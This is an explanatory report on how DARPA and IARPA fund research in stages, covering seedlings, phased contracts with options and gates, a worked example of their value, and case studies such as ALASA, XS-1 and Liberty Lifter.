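# DARPA seedlings and phased programs: staged research funding, its record, and its use for AI alignment

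## How staged research funding works and why it can be worth paying for

Staged research funding means paying for research in steps and deciding between steps whether to continue. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has worked this way for decades, and newer agencies have copied it. When someone at DARPA has an untested idea, the agency can first pay for a seedling, a small, short study of whether the idea is plausible enough to deserve more funding. If it is, DARPA may start a program, which is a multi-year effort with one technical goal, several funded teams and a planned end. Programs usually run in phases, and at the end of a phase DARPA can stop or continue with fewer teams.

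The drawbacks of staged funding are that seedlings delay the main work, good tests cost money, and stopping a project disappoints people who have spent years on it. Other funders might still want the benefits, including those who support AI alignment research (research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend). They would need to know what produces the benefits and when those benefits disappear.

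### DARPA and its program managers

The US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, created DARPA in 1958, partly because the Soviet Union had launched the first Sputnik satellite the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2021 briefing for Congress, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*. DARPA says its budget was $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026 and that the president asked Congress for $5.039 billion for 2027. It has no laboratories of its own and pays companies, universities and outside laboratories, known as performers, to do the research. In fiscal 2020, industry did 62% of the work by value and universities 18%. Two later US agencies follow the same model: the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which serves the intelligence agencies, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), in the Department of Energy.

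Much depends on DARPA's program managers, who number about 100 according to Grayson's *DARPA's Innovation Model* (2020). They are technical experts who join DARPA for a limited term, generally three to five years. Each designs a program, recommends the teams and, if the work goes badly, recommends stopping it. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic science, where program managers generally inherit their programs, must use panels of outside reviewers and choose projects mostly by the panels' rankings. DARPA's managers may ignore such rankings. DARPA (2023) tells them in its staff guide to weigh the reviews, use their own judgment, and record their reasons when they overrule a reviewer.

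Ranka (2019), in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation*, draws on five years as a program manager and compares the job to being a company's chief executive, technology chief and finance chief at once. The DARPA director and the head of the manager's technical office act as the board. They review progress against the targets the manager originally proposed and, in Ranka's account, readily terminate programs that miss them. To end a project before its agreed end date, a program manager needs the approval of both, but the manager's recommendation carries far more weight than it would at most federal research agencies.

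### The eight questions and the call for proposals

Before there is a program, its manager has to persuade the director that there should be one. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, drew up eight questions for this purpose, and DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* presents them as the test for every proposed program. In paraphrase:

1. What is the aim, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where does current practice run out?
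3. What is new in the approach, and why should it work?
4. Who would care, and what would success change?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it is succeeding?

The last question matters most for staging because it requires the manager to set the exams before anyone has spent money or has results to defend. A manager who set the pass mark after seeing the results could nearly always choose one that the project had met.

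Ranka holds that a program is not ready to start if some of Heilmeier's questions about it are unanswered. Seedlings help answer them. In its *Strategic Technology Office-wide Announcement* (2025), an open call for new ideas, DARPA gives priority to short exploratory studies and describes the ideal one as helping a program manager answer some of the questions. Ranka knows of no way to tell whether a new program will succeed, and trusts the questions only to expose one that nobody has thought through.

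Once the director approves, the program manager writes a broad agency announcement, a public call for research proposals that sets out a problem and the measures of success but leaves the method to the bidders. DARPA's rules allow staff to use one only when they can expect proposals with differing technical approaches. A program-specific announcement seeks teams for one program. An office-wide announcement covers the whole field of a technical office, stays open for a year or so, and, according to DARPA, is the usual route to a seedling. Some recent calls have other names, such as program solicitation, and use more flexible contracting law, but they serve the same purpose.

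Ranka estimates that it takes about six months to get from the director's approval to the first day of technical work, and calls that incredibly efficient for a government agency. The separate steps add up to more than that: a month to write the announcement, 45 to 60 days for proposals, two months to judge them and three to sign contracts. Running a seedling before a program adds the seedling's own months to this already slow process.

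### Phases, options and gates

A phase is a stretch of funded work with its own budget, length and targets. For example, DARPA's *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (2026) is a call for teams to speed up the flight testing of new aircraft. DARPA wants software that models an aircraft, chooses the most informative next manoeuvre and learns from the result, so that testers need a tenth as many test points. The agency plans to spend six months building the testing infrastructure. Teams then work for 12 months in Phase 1 (the "base") and 18 months in Phase 2 (the "option").

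Those labels describe a contract in which the agency commits to the base period and pays for the option only if it later chooses to. Bidders for CyPhER Forge must price both phases at the outset, so DARPA knows the price of continuing before it decides whether to continue. This kind of contract also suits small projects. For its CLARA program on high-assurance AI, DARPA (2026) capped each award at a total of $2 million, covering a feasibility study as the base and a proof of concept as the option.

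Each phase of CyPhER Forge has numerical targets, most with a minimum, called the threshold, and a more ambitious objective. In Phase 1 a team's model must produce a prediction in under ten minutes, and the objective is ten seconds. In Phase 2 the threshold is one second and the objective is a tenth of a second. The permitted rate of missed safety alarms falls from under 10% to under 1%. On some measures, DARPA ranks the teams instead of setting a pass mark.

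A government team runs the tests, partly on flight data withheld from the performers so they can't tune their models to it. DARPA will take the top performers from Phase 1 into Phase 2. A decision point like this, at the end of a phase or at a critical milestone, is called a gate or go/no-go decision. Funding several teams in one phase and fewer in the next is called down-selection.

A program can have gates within a phase as well as between phases. DARPA's *Crystal Palace* (2025), a call for new ways to grow complex crystals for electronics, has two 18-month phases, but DARPA reserves the right to drop teams at any milestone, with advice from an outside group of experts. DARPA also pays by milestone. A team earns 20% of its Phase 1 money around month 6 for demonstrating a growth tool, another 20% around month 9 for a first small crystal, and 25% around month 15 for growing that crystal two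 inches wide and producing small samples of three more. If a team stalls at month 9, DARPA has spent less than half the price of the phase on it.

A count of terminations alone will miss many decisions not to continue, because an agency that declines an option has not terminated the award, which runs to the end of the agreed period. A funder also cannot drop the weakest team in a program without losing part of the technology when each team is building a different part. The chapter *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* gives the example of a technology that needs several hardware components and software, each built by a different team.

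DARPA's stealth aircraft of the 1970s went through all of these stages in about two years. Cheney and Van Atta's *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* traces it to a 1974 suggestion for a combat plane that radar could barely detect. DARPA paid for small preliminary studies at three aircraft makers, then signed three formal study contracts. Lockheed, which DARPA had not invited, asked to take part without pay. By the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs, and in 1976 Lockheed alone won Phase II, to build and fly a prototype. The aircraft flew successfully in 1977, and the Air Force took the work over to produce the F-117A. DARPA calls a handover to a military service, a company or another funder a transition.

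The decision at that gate was only partly technical. Heilmeier, then director, refused to go ahead without the Air Force's backing, and the Air Force agreed only on condition that the money did not come out of its existing programs. Cheney and Van Atta warn that they picked cases with plenty of information and that DARPA publicizes its successes more than its failures. The stealth case shows how staging works, but it is poor evidence of how often staging succeeds.

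### Buying the right to continue

Paying for a small study first lets a funder learn more before deciding whether to invest in the full program. Economists call this a real option because it works like a financial option. Someone who buys an option on a share pays a little now for the right, but not the duty, to buy the share later at a fixed price. If the share price falls, the buyer lets the option lapse and loses only the small payment. In staged research funding, the seedling or the base period of a contract is the small payment, and the program or the next phase is the later purchase.

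An example with invented figures shows how much this can be worth. A program costs $30 million, and its result is worth $100 million to the funder if the idea behind it works and nothing if it doesn't. The idea has a 20% chance of working, so the result is worth $20 million on average, and a funder who pays for the whole program outright loses $10 million on average. A sensible funder would decline it, along with any program with the same cost and payoff whose chance of success is below 30%.

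Suppose that a seedling costs $0.5 million and gives a good result 80% of the time if the idea works and 20% of the time if it does not. For 100 such ideas, the average results would be as follows.

| | Idea works | Idea does not work | All ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good seedling result | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Bad seedling result | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

32% of seedlings succeed, and a success raises the chance that the idea works from 20% to 50%. The program then returns $50 million on average and costs $30 million, for a gain of $20 million. After a bad result, the chance is 4 in 68, about 6%, and the funder should stop. An average gain of $20 million in 32% of cases is worth $6.4 million per idea, or $5.9 million after paying $0.5 million for the seedling. Paying for everything at once would lose an average of $10 million on the same idea.

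Even with staging, half the programs that go ahead in this example still fail, and the funder wrongly abandons four good ideas in every hundred. Real odds may be much worse. Ranka, a former manager, estimates that five or ten DARPA programs in a hundred meet their goals and reach users. This is his impression rather than an audited count, and meeting those two conditions is harder than showing that an idea works. At odds of one in ten, a $30 million program would have to be worth more than $300 million when it succeeded to justify its cost.

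The staged plan loses money if the funder cannot stop and funds the program even after every bad result. Over 100 ideas, that means 68 extra programs at $30 million each, or $2,040 million, in return for four successes worth $400 million in total. The extra loss is $1,640 million, or $16.4 million per idea, which turns the staged plan's average gain of $5.9 million per idea into a loss of $10.5 million. That equals the loss from funding everything outright plus the wasted price of the seedling.

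Most funders will stop some programs after bad seedling results and continue others. If a funder continues after a fraction *f* of bad results, the plan is worth 5.9 − 16.4*f* million dollars, which reaches zero when *f* is about 0.36. A funder that continues more often than that, which in the table means after more than about 25 of the 68 bad results, would do better to fund nothing at all.

### When the option is worth having

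The example shows that staged funding is worthwhile only if the first stage is cheap and informative and the funder acts on what it learns.

A seedling needs to be cheap, though the example leaves a generous margin. The seedling could cost up to $6.4 million, about a fifth of the program, before the plan became worse than doing nothing. Delay often matters more than the money. A seedling makes any result arrive later, and in a fast-moving field a late result may be worth less. If the delay cut the value of success from $100 million to about $63 million, the staged plan would only break even, although the seedling itself cost little.

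The seedling has to be informative. A test that is right 80% of the time is a good one. If the seedling were right only 60% of the time, a good result would raise the program's chance of success from 20% to about 27%, still short of the 30% it needs. The funder should then stop whatever the result, and the $0.5 million would be wasted. With these figures, the seedling has to be right about 65% of the time to pay for itself.

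A seedling's value depends as much on the idea's starting odds as on the seedling's accuracy. If the idea started with an 80% chance of success, a bad seedling result would still leave it at 50%, which is good enough to fund. The seedling would be useless because no result could change the decision. Staging is most useful for ideas close to the funding threshold, where one study can change the decision.

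Gates inside a program often need more accurate tests than seedlings do, because money already spent no longer counts in the decision to continue. Suppose that after a good seedling the funder splits the $30 million program into a $10 million first phase and a $20 million second phase, with another 80%-accurate test between them. A bad result would cut the chance of success from 50% to 20%. A 20% chance of $100 million is worth $20 million, exactly what the second phase would cost, so the gate would add no value. If the test were 90% accurate, a bad result would leave a 10% chance, stopping would clearly be the better choice, and the gate would add $5 million to the program's average value. This is a reason for DARPA to pay for a separate test team and hidden flight data in CyPhER Forge, even though relying on performers' own progress reports would be cheaper.

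The 36% threshold concerns whether the funder acts on a stage's results, and some of DARPA's arrangements make that easier while others make it harder. A program manager who arrives with an idea has perhaps four years to realize it, and is also the person who should recommend ending it. Ranka writes that the real excitement of the job is seeing your own idea through to completion. However, the two directors review every program, and neither has the manager's personal stake in it. In Ranka's account, managers fail if they misunderstand the problem, set poor targets or neglect the risks, but not if the problem proves too hard for now. Managers who believe this will find it easier to report a bad result.

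DARPA's written rules do not determine how often it stops programs. In its guide, DARPA asks managers to consider, before they publish a call for proposals, how they will decide whether a multi-phase program continues, but it leaves the method to them. Cheney and Van Atta found no single DARPA process in the nine programs they studied. At times managers had very little oversight, while Anthony Tether, director from 2001, shaped many programs himself. The same contract option could therefore be reviewed strictly in one year and leniently in another.

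## DARPA seedlings: small studies that come before a program

The worked example assumed a seedling that cost half a million dollars and gave the right answer 80% of the time. DARPA's seedlings cost about that much or somewhat more. It is much harder to find out how accurate they are or how often DARPA acts on their results, because the agency publishes a great deal about how to apply for a seedling but very little about what happens afterwards.

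### What a seedling is for

In its 2017 guide for newcomers, DARPA describes a seedling as a three-to-nine-month project in which very few people answer one specific question. In a later leaflet, DARPA gives the length as six to nine months. In both, DARPA says the aim is to move an idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". Tompkins (2017), a DARPA official, compared this with the aim of a program, which is to turn a possibility into a capability.

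"Mere doubt" is a deliberately low bar. A seedling meets it by giving people who had dismissed an idea a reason to take it seriously, without having to prove that the idea works. In the worked example, this meant going from a 20% chance of success to 50%. DARPA tells applicants that mere doubt is a good place for a new program to start, because the agency has no interest in small improvements. An idea that most experts already expect to work is probably too safe for DARPA.

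The guide and the leaflet don't list a cost for seedlings. In *Microsystems Technology Office (MTO) Office-wide*, a call that closed in March 2024, DARPA defined a study as a single phase of work that takes less than 12 months and costs less than $1 million. DARPA's small business awards, which also begin with a feasibility study, have a similar purpose but different rules, as do the "opportunity seeds" of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

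### From an idea to a program

A seedling often starts with a conversation. DARPA advises researchers to contact a program manager before they write a proposal, especially if the idea is entirely their own. Federal Times reported in 2017 that Bill Regli, then acting director of the Defense Sciences Office, told researchers to seek out the newest managers, because they want partners and are more likely to be at the early stage of a project, when proposals matter most. He also advised bringing a problem nobody knows how to solve, because researchers too often arrive with a favourite technique and no clear use for it.

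The researcher then sends a short description to the office's open call. In its *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), DARPA requires an executive summary or abstract before it will consider a full proposal. It tries to reply within 30 days, encouraging or discouraging the next step. Discouraged researchers may still send a full proposal, but they must attach the letter. Each lead researcher can have only one summary or abstract under review at a time, so a slow reply holds up their other ideas. After 60 days without an answer, they may send another.

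Other offices have different rules. In *Microsystems Technology Office (MTO) Office-wide* (2024), the microsystems office encouraged abstracts but did not require them. The Strategic Technology Office accepts full proposals only by invitation, and DARPA requires the idea to fit the expertise and research interests of the office's program managers. This is sensible because a seedling that interests no manager is unlikely to lead to further work, but it also means the ideas DARPA tests depend on who works there.

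If DARPA selects the proposal, the two sides sign a contract. For proposals of up to $2 million, the defense sciences and microsystems offices offer a quicker route, in which bidders who accept set conditions receive the award within 30 days of selection.

Once the team has a result, the program manager can propose a full program to the agency's leaders. Stuart Wolf, a program manager from 1993 to 2005, told Cheney and Van Atta that this was very straightforward. He would propose an idea to the director of the Defense Sciences Office and then pitch it to the DARPA director. The call for the resulting program is open to all capable bidders, so the team that ran the seedling has no guaranteed place in it.

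If a seedling takes nine months and launching the program takes the six months that Ranka allows, the program's teams start work 15 months after the seedling begins. Awarding the seedling takes more time before that.

### Two seedlings that became programs

The clearest documented case is a program on topological data analysis. Topology is the mathematical study of the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. Gunnar Carlsson, a mathematician at Stanford, thought its methods could find patterns in very large data sets. The National Science Foundation (NSF) was already paying for the pure mathematics. Benjamin Mann, a program director there, arranged for Carlsson to give a lecture and for Douglas Cochran, who managed DARPA's mathematics programs, to attend. Cochran liked the idea and found seedling money for it.

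The seedling revealed patterns in a data set that existing methods had missed. Meanwhile, Cochran attracted Mann to DARPA with the prospect of a larger program and advised Mann on designing one. Mann joined in June 2004, and DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, approved a full multi-year program because of the seedling's results. The program ran until about 2008. In 2008, Carlsson and some younger colleagues founded a data analysis company, Ayasdi. Cheney and Van Atta don't report how much the seedling cost.

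The result clearly mattered to the decision, but so did personal connections. Mann and Carlsson had the same doctoral adviser, and Mann promoted the idea at the NSF before running the program at DARPA. Nobody in this account independently tested the seedling's findings before Tether approved the program.

Wolf's work on magnetic electronics began with a $5 million "super-seedling", as Wolf called it. The money came from the Technology Reinvestment Project, a 1990s scheme for technologies with both military and civilian uses. Participants including IBM, Motorola and Cornell University looked for uses of giant magnetoresistance, an effect in which a magnetic field sharply changes the electrical resistance of a stack of very thin layers. The seedling led to magnetic sensors and to a memory chip that keeps its data when the power is off. The program that followed, which Wolf named Spintronics,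 lasted ten years. Industry paid 20% of its cost in the first year and a growing share after that.

A $5 million seedling is expensive by DARPA's usual standards. In the worked example, a seedling that cost this much would cut the average gain per idea from $5.9 million to $1.4 million. A study that large is more like the first phase of a program than a quick check on plausibility.

Cheney and Van Atta traced programs back to their origins, so their method could not find seedlings that never led to a program.

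### Faster contracts, longer studies

DARPA has tried to reduce the delay that seedlings cause by speeding up contracting. Its Defense Sciences Office developed a streamlined call for proposals, named Disruptioneering, that other parts of the agency adopted. In these calls, DARPA publishes a narrow topic, gives bidders a short deadline and promises to make awards by a fixed date.

In *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), DARPA extended the approach to AI research in every office. It offered up to $1 million per award, with work starting within three months of a topic's publication and a finding on feasibility due within 18 months of the award. It hoped successful projects would lead to larger programs. For one topic, *Reduction of Entropy for Probabilistic Organization (REPO)*, the $1 million covered both a Phase 1 base and a Phase 2 option.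 According to SamSearch's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024), an AI Exploration call opened in December 2024 and closed a year later. It is unclear whether DARPA has replaced it.

The microsystems office followed in 2019 with Microsystems Exploration. DARPA (2019) promised awards within 90 days for projects of up to 18 months, and ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA to Invest in Microsystem Research Projects* reported a ceiling of $1 million per project. By 2024, the ceiling had risen to $2 million, the maximum length to 24 months and the promised time to award to 120 days (DARPA, *Microsystems Exploration*, 2024).

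Under the 2024 rules, a two-phase topic puts a feasibility phase and an optional proof-of-concept phase in one contract, as CLARA does. As in some larger programs, bidders price both phases in advance and DARPA pays by milestone. DARPA can then exercise any number of the options, or none, depending on the teams' technical performance in Phase 1 and the money available. Because the second phase is already in the contract, DARPA can continue without another competition.

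DARPA's *Disruptioneering* (2025) has the same basic structure but leaves the budget and length to each topic. Some topics have only one phase. DARPA asks bidders to keep proposals valid for 365 days because it may award Phase 2 later. It also reserves the right to award both phases together. If it did so without attaching conditions to Phase 2, there would be no gate between the phases.

CLARA, the program on high-assurance AI, began as a Disruptioneering topic. It funds research on combining machine learning, which finds patterns in data, with automated reasoning, which draws conclusions by logical rules. Phase 1 lasts 15 months, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. In answers to bidders' questions, DARPA (2026) said that a team could meet the Phase 1 targets by integrating one kind of machine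 learning with one kind of automated reasoning, but would need more than one such pair for Phase 2.

DARPA's *Seedling Week* (2024) describes a different method that the biology office tried. The office published its call on January 31, 2024, asked for abstracts by February 14 and scheduled video presentations for the week of March 25. Each team had 30 minutes to present and 15 for questions. DARPA planned to choose the winners on the day they presented and sign contracts that afternoon. It offered up to six awards of at most $500,000 each. Rejected teams could try again through the office's general call. The call did not mention a second phase, so a team with a good result would need a new award to continue.

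| | Most per award | Longest project | Phases in one contract | Planned time from call to award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Exploration (2018) | $1 million | 18 months | Base and option | 3 months |
| Microsystems Exploration (2024) | $2 million | 24 months | Feasibility study, or feasibility study with a proof-of-concept option | 120 days |
| Disruptioneering (2025) | Set for each topic ($2 million for CLARA) | Set for each topic | Base, or base and option | 120 days |
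| Seedling Week (2024) | $500,000 | Not stated | One | About 8 weeks |

These schemes might start sooner than an ordinary seedling, but most don't finish sooner. A Microsystems Exploration project that begins four months after the call and runs for 24 months will give its final result at month 28, while a traditional seedling takes at most nine months once it is under way. The longer project produces a proof of concept, which is stronger evidence than a feasibility study, and a manager could pitch a program on the Phase 1 result alone. But a manager who waits for the final result will have used up half or more of a four-year term.

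### IARPA's published list

IARPA also uses seedlings and has been more open about them than DARPA. As of December 2020, IARPA's *Seedling Information* covered 54 past seedlings, with 18 on analysis, 14 on collecting intelligence, 13 on computing and nine on anticipating events. For most of them, IARPA named the organization that did the work and described the study's aim in a paragraph. It gave no costs.

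Seedlings have covered a wide range of subjects. Michigan State University worked on matching fingerprints left at a scene, and Vanderbilt University on detecting diseases from the contents of trapped mosquitoes. Some seedlings explained a problem instead of producing a technology. SRI International, a research institute, studied why speech recognition software fails, partly by altering data to match the software's statistical assumptions one at a time.

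IARPA linked the seedling to a named program in only two entries. One, a University of Central Florida project on working out where a photograph or video was taken, supported the Finder program. The other, Dynamic Deep Displays, was a 12-month project on three-dimensional displays that need no special glasses. In 2011 it showed that certain light-sensitive materials could make holograms that update, and improved brightness, image speed and energy efficiency tenfold each. IARPA used the project's measurements to set many of the targets for its Synthetic Holographic Observation program.

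Besides raising or lowering the odds of success, a seedling can show a program manager which targets are demanding but possible, a benefit the worked example left out. A program with badly chosen targets may continue when it should stop, or stop when it should continue, so a seedling can make every later gate more useful.

The list is too incomplete to give a reliable conversion rate, which would be about 4% for two programs from 54 seedlings. IARPA wrote most of the entries as plans, with no result. For example, it hoped that seedlings at Dartmouth College and Carnegie Mellon University would lay the groundwork for larger programs, but did not record whether they had. It also did not describe any of the 54 as having shown that an idea would not work, though some very probably did, since an agency that tests unlikely ideas should expect many to fail.

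### How many seedlings become programs

There appears to be no public count of how many DARPA or IARPA seedlings become programs, so people outside the agencies can't tell whether seedlings work as tests. If nearly all of them led to programs, managers would be deciding to start the programs before the seedlings were done. A very low rate might mean that the agencies were testing hopeless ideas or ignoring good results.

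Even a published conversion rate would not show whether seedlings helped a funder choose better programs. In the worked example, 32 of every 100 seedlings gave a good result, and the funder gained $5.9 million per idea by continuing only those 32. Suppose another funder also turned 32 of every 100 seedlings into programs but ignored the results. Its programs would have the original 20% chance of success and lose $10 million each on average. Including the cost of the seedlings, it would lose $3.7 million per idea, with the same conversion rate as the first funder.

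To tell them apart, an agency would have to record each seedling's result as well as the decision that followed. The most informative figure would be the share of bad results that led to programs anyway, which has to stay below about 36% in the worked example. The published accounts contain no information about this share for DARPA or IARPA.

### Seedlings that fail and seedlings that nobody takes up

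A seedling that ends because the idea looked wrong has served its purpose and saved the cost of a program. A seedling can also produce a good result and still not lead to a program because the manager left, the director preferred another idea or the money ran out. The agency has then paid for useful information without using it. A count of seedlings without programs would not distinguish these cases.

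An idea can depend on one program manager's interest from the start, because few researchers whom a manager turns down can count on the director to step in. Abraham Karem, an aircraft designer, was an exception. In 1978 he proposed a drone that could stay in the air for days. Cheney and Van Atta report that the program manager did not pursue the proposal, and that DARPA's director, Robert Fossum, overruled the manager and paid for the work from the director's budget. Karem built a prototype, DARPA paid for flight tests, and in 1984 it started the Amber program to build a larger version. The Predator drone descends from Amber.

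A promising study can also stall. In the 1970s DARPA asked MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to develop a plan for hitting distant battlefield targets by linking airborne radar, missiles and guided munitions. The concepts were in place by 1976, but the program, Assault Breaker, did not begin until 1978. A new administration had brought in new leaders, and one of them, Fossum, worried that the plan relied on too many unproven parts working together. The delay came partly from doubts about the idea and partly from the change in leadership, and the dates alone would not distinguish these causes.

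One seedling on IARPA's list may be an example of a good result that went no further. It used computer models of groups of intelligence analysts to study how a group fixates on a single explanation and ignores evidence against it. The work ended in early 2011, and IARPA judged the tools a viable way to explore the problem but named no program that followed. Perhaps no manager wanted to take the work on, the seedling had answered the question well enough, or a program followed that isn't on the list.

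Fixed terms make it more likely that good seedlings lose their sponsors. Cochran left DARPA in 2005, soon after the topological data program got approval, but he had already recruited Mann, who stayed until 2010. Wolf avoided the problem by staying for 12 years, about three times the normal term. Otherwise, a seedling needs a new manager to adopt it, and new managers usually bring their own ideas. Two-phase contracts help only partly, because DARPA can still decline the Phase 2 option for lack of money after a good Phase 1.

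In the worked example, neglecting good seedlings costs much less than continuing bad ones. If the funder stopped after every bad result but followed up only half of the good ones, it would still gain $2.7 million per idea. It could neglect about nine in ten good seedlings before the plan lost money. A good seedling that nobody follows up wastes only the small amount spent on it. The larger loss is what the program might have achieved, which never appears in a budget.

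DARPA can recover some of that loss if it keeps good records. Cheney and Van Atta found that when DARPA cancelled or redefined a program because the time wasn't right, it often started another once the technology had advanced. They also found that the agency's informality weakens its institutional memory. A later manager can revive a neglected seedling only if they know that it took place, what it found and why it stopped.

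## Launch vehicles and aircraft: three DARPA programs stopped mid-phase

DARPA's large programs leave a better public record than its seedlings because companies announce their contracts, trade reporters write about cancellations, and DARPA describes its bigger programs by name in its yearly budget books. Three launch vehicle and aircraft programs can be followed from the first awards to the end. DARPA gave up launching satellites from a fighter jet after the rocket fuel exploded in tests. Its reusable spaceplane program ended when Boeing, the only team left, withdrew. It stopped work on a giant seaplane before anyone had built one at full size. All three programs ended partway through a phase rather than between phases.

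### ALASA: a fuel that exploded

The Airborne Launch Assist Space Access program (ALASA) aimed to put satellites of up to 45 kilograms into low orbit within 24 hours of a request, for less than $1 million a launch. DARPA wanted to cut the cost of launching a small satellite from about $66,000 per kilogram in 2012 to about $22,000. A fighter jet would carry a small rocket to about 12,000 metres and release it, so DARPA could launch from an ordinary runway without waiting for a slot at one of the few US launch sites.

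In Phase 1, which began in 2012, Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Virgin Galactic each designed a complete system, and three other companies worked on separate technologies. SpaceNews reported awards of $6.2 million to Lockheed Martin, $4.5 million to Boeing, $2.3 million to Northrop Grumman and $1.9 million to Space Information Laboratories. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2014) reported another $969,396 for a small firm, Ventions. These five awards total about $15.9 million, roughly a tenth of the $164 million DARPA said it had for the whole program, but neither source gives an amount for Virgin Galactic.

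Boeing won the Phase 2 contract in March 2014. According to SpaceNews, the contract was worth up to $104.6 million, with $30.6 million for an 11-month base period and options worth $72 million and $2 million. DARPA planned 12 orbital launches.

Boeing's design depended on a new propellant that combined a fuel, acetylene, and an oxidizer, nitrous oxide, in one liquid. A rocket that burns it needs less plumbing and can carry more payload. In *ALASA Getting Closer to Delivering Big Things in Small Packages to Space* (2015), DARPA called the propellant perhaps the most daring technology in the program and made the launches conditional on successful tests of it. Phase 2 therefore had a gate before the launches, which were the most visible and probably the most expensive part of the work.

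The propellant exploded in a test in Utah in April 2015 and again in August. That November Brad Tousley, who ran DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, told SpaceNews that the agency had stopped planning launches. DARPA had concluded that the propellant was too risky to carry under a piloted aircraft. It kept funding research, partly because the propellant might still suit a ground-launched rocket. By late 2016 ALASA had shrunk to a study of propellant chemistry, and DARPA was closing it, according to *Capabilities on the cusp*, an account from inside the agency published in The Space Review.

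DARPA itself decided to stop ALASA, at a test it had named in advance. Stopping saved at most the $74 million of options in Boeing's contract, and probably less. The base period was due to end in February 2015 and both explosions came later, so DARPA had either extended that period or taken up an option. *Changes in DARPA rocket projects*, a post on the space blog Behind the Black, put ALASA's budget at $80 million over two fiscal years, far more than the cost of Boeing's base period.

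DARPA can be criticized for choosing Boeing's design before learning how the propellant behaved in large tests. *Space Programs and Technology* (2014), a DARPA budget book, lists propellant studies among the agency's plans for 2014, when it had already held a critical design review. Boeing maintained that it had learned to mix, store and transfer the liquid safely, so earlier and smaller tests might have looked reassuring. Even so, DARPA can only catch a problem at a gate if someone has tested for it by then. Between Phases 1 and 2, it compared three designs without settling whether the boldest part of the winning one would work, and when that part failed, it had no other team to turn to.

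DARPA reused ALASA's automatic flight-termination technology, which ends a failing flight without a human command, in its XS-1 spaceplane. It also made another attempt at quick, cheap launches through a prize contest, the DARPA Launch Challenge, which its leaders approved in April 2018. Many rocket companies by then had private investors and little need for development money, so DARPA offered $400,000 for qualifying, $2 million for a first launch and $10 million for a second from another site. Of 55 interested companies, three qualified and only Astra was ready in time. Astra called off its last attempt 53 seconds before launch on March 2, 2020, and DARPA kept the $12 million. A prize leaves the companies to bear the cost of failure, but it works only where someone else is already paying for the research.

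### XS-1: the company that left

The Experimental Spaceplane program, or XS-1, aimed to develop a reusable booster that could fly ten times in ten days, at an eventual cost of about $5 million a flight. In July 2014 DARPA hired teams led by Boeing, Masten Space Systems and Northrop Grumman for Phase 1. Boeing's share was $4 million, according to Defense Daily's *DARPA Awards Contracts For XS-1 Experimental Spaceplane Design*. DARPA had planned to choose one team in 2015 and fly in 2018. Instead it gave all three more design money in July 2015, according to SpaceNews. It chose Boeing only in May 2017.

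Boeing's agreement was worth $146 million and covered both remaining phases. Boeing would build the vehicle, Phantom Express, by 2019 in Phase 2 and make 12 to 15 test flights starting in 2020 in Phase 3. The agreement was an "other transaction", a flexible form outside the usual procurement rules, and it required Boeing to contribute its own money, according to *Boeing drops out of DARPA spaceplane program* (2020).

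On January 22, 2020, DARPA announced that Boeing was withdrawing immediately from the agency's spaceplane program. Boeing said only that it had decided this after a detailed review and would apply what it had learned to other work. A DARPA spokesman said that Boeing's withdrawal officially cancelled the program, according to GovCon Wire's *Boeing to Focus on Other Programs After DARPA Spaceplane Withdrawal Decision*.

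DARPA said the engineering had revealed "no technical showstoppers", in a statement that GeekWire published. This is limited evidence, because it rests on detailed engineering rather than flights and comes from the agency that chose the design. But if DARPA was right, the program failed because one company no longer wanted to pay its share.

Both DARPA and the performer could choose whether to continue. A company that pays part of the cost can compare what it still has to spend with the business it expects afterwards, and leave if the project no longer looks worthwhile. Cost-sharing reduces what the agency pays for a phase, but it also makes it easier for the performer to quit. DARPA had also narrowed the program to one team nearly three years earlier, and XCOR, Masten's partner, had gone out of business. Keeping a second team through part of Phase 2 would have cost more, but it would have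 given DARPA another team to continue with.

The program did not stop at a planned gate. Phase 2 was already past its 2019 date, and DARPA and Boeing had to negotiate how to end the agreement. DARPA avoided paying the remainder of the $146 million, though the announcements did not include that amount. For the money it had already paid, DARPA received engineering results but no flight data.

### Liberty Lifter: a design that worked on paper

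An aircraft that flies just above a surface gets extra lift from the air trapped beneath its wings. DARPA wanted to use this effect and low-cost manufacturing to build a seaplane that could carry 170,000 pounds (about 77 tonnes) and operate in waves of up to four metres. That is roughly the load of the Air Force's C-17 transport.

In February 2023 DARPA chose two teams with different designs for Liberty Lifter, one led by General Atomics and the other by Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing subsidiary (DARPA, 2023). In late 2023 it moved the technically risky work earlier in the program, which was close to the opposite of ALASA's order, and in early 2024 it dropped General Atomics (UAS Vision, *DARPA Axes Giant Liberty Lifter Wing-In-Ground Effect Seaplane*).

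By February 2025 Aurora was in Phase 1C, which continued the design work. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aurora progresses on job to build large seaplane with complex controls*, it still had a preliminary design review ahead, and the target for first flight had moved from 2027 to 2029. Phase 1C also included the first orders for components with long lead times, so each month of delay would have made stopping more expensive.

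DARPA ended the Liberty Lifter program in June 2025, earlier than planned and apparently before the design review. Its explanations don't quite match. DARPA told Rosenberg, in *DARPA ends Liberty Lifter wing-in-ground craft programme*, that simulations and scale-model tests had shown the design to be technically feasible, and that the team had built samples with its new manufacturing methods and stress-tested them. But Everstine's *DARPA Ends Liberty Lifter Program* reports that DARPA had also decided that building the aircraft was not cost-effective or feasible. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, who had taken over in May, later told an industry meeting that the program had failed to "meet its metrics" and that manufacturing had been harder than expected.

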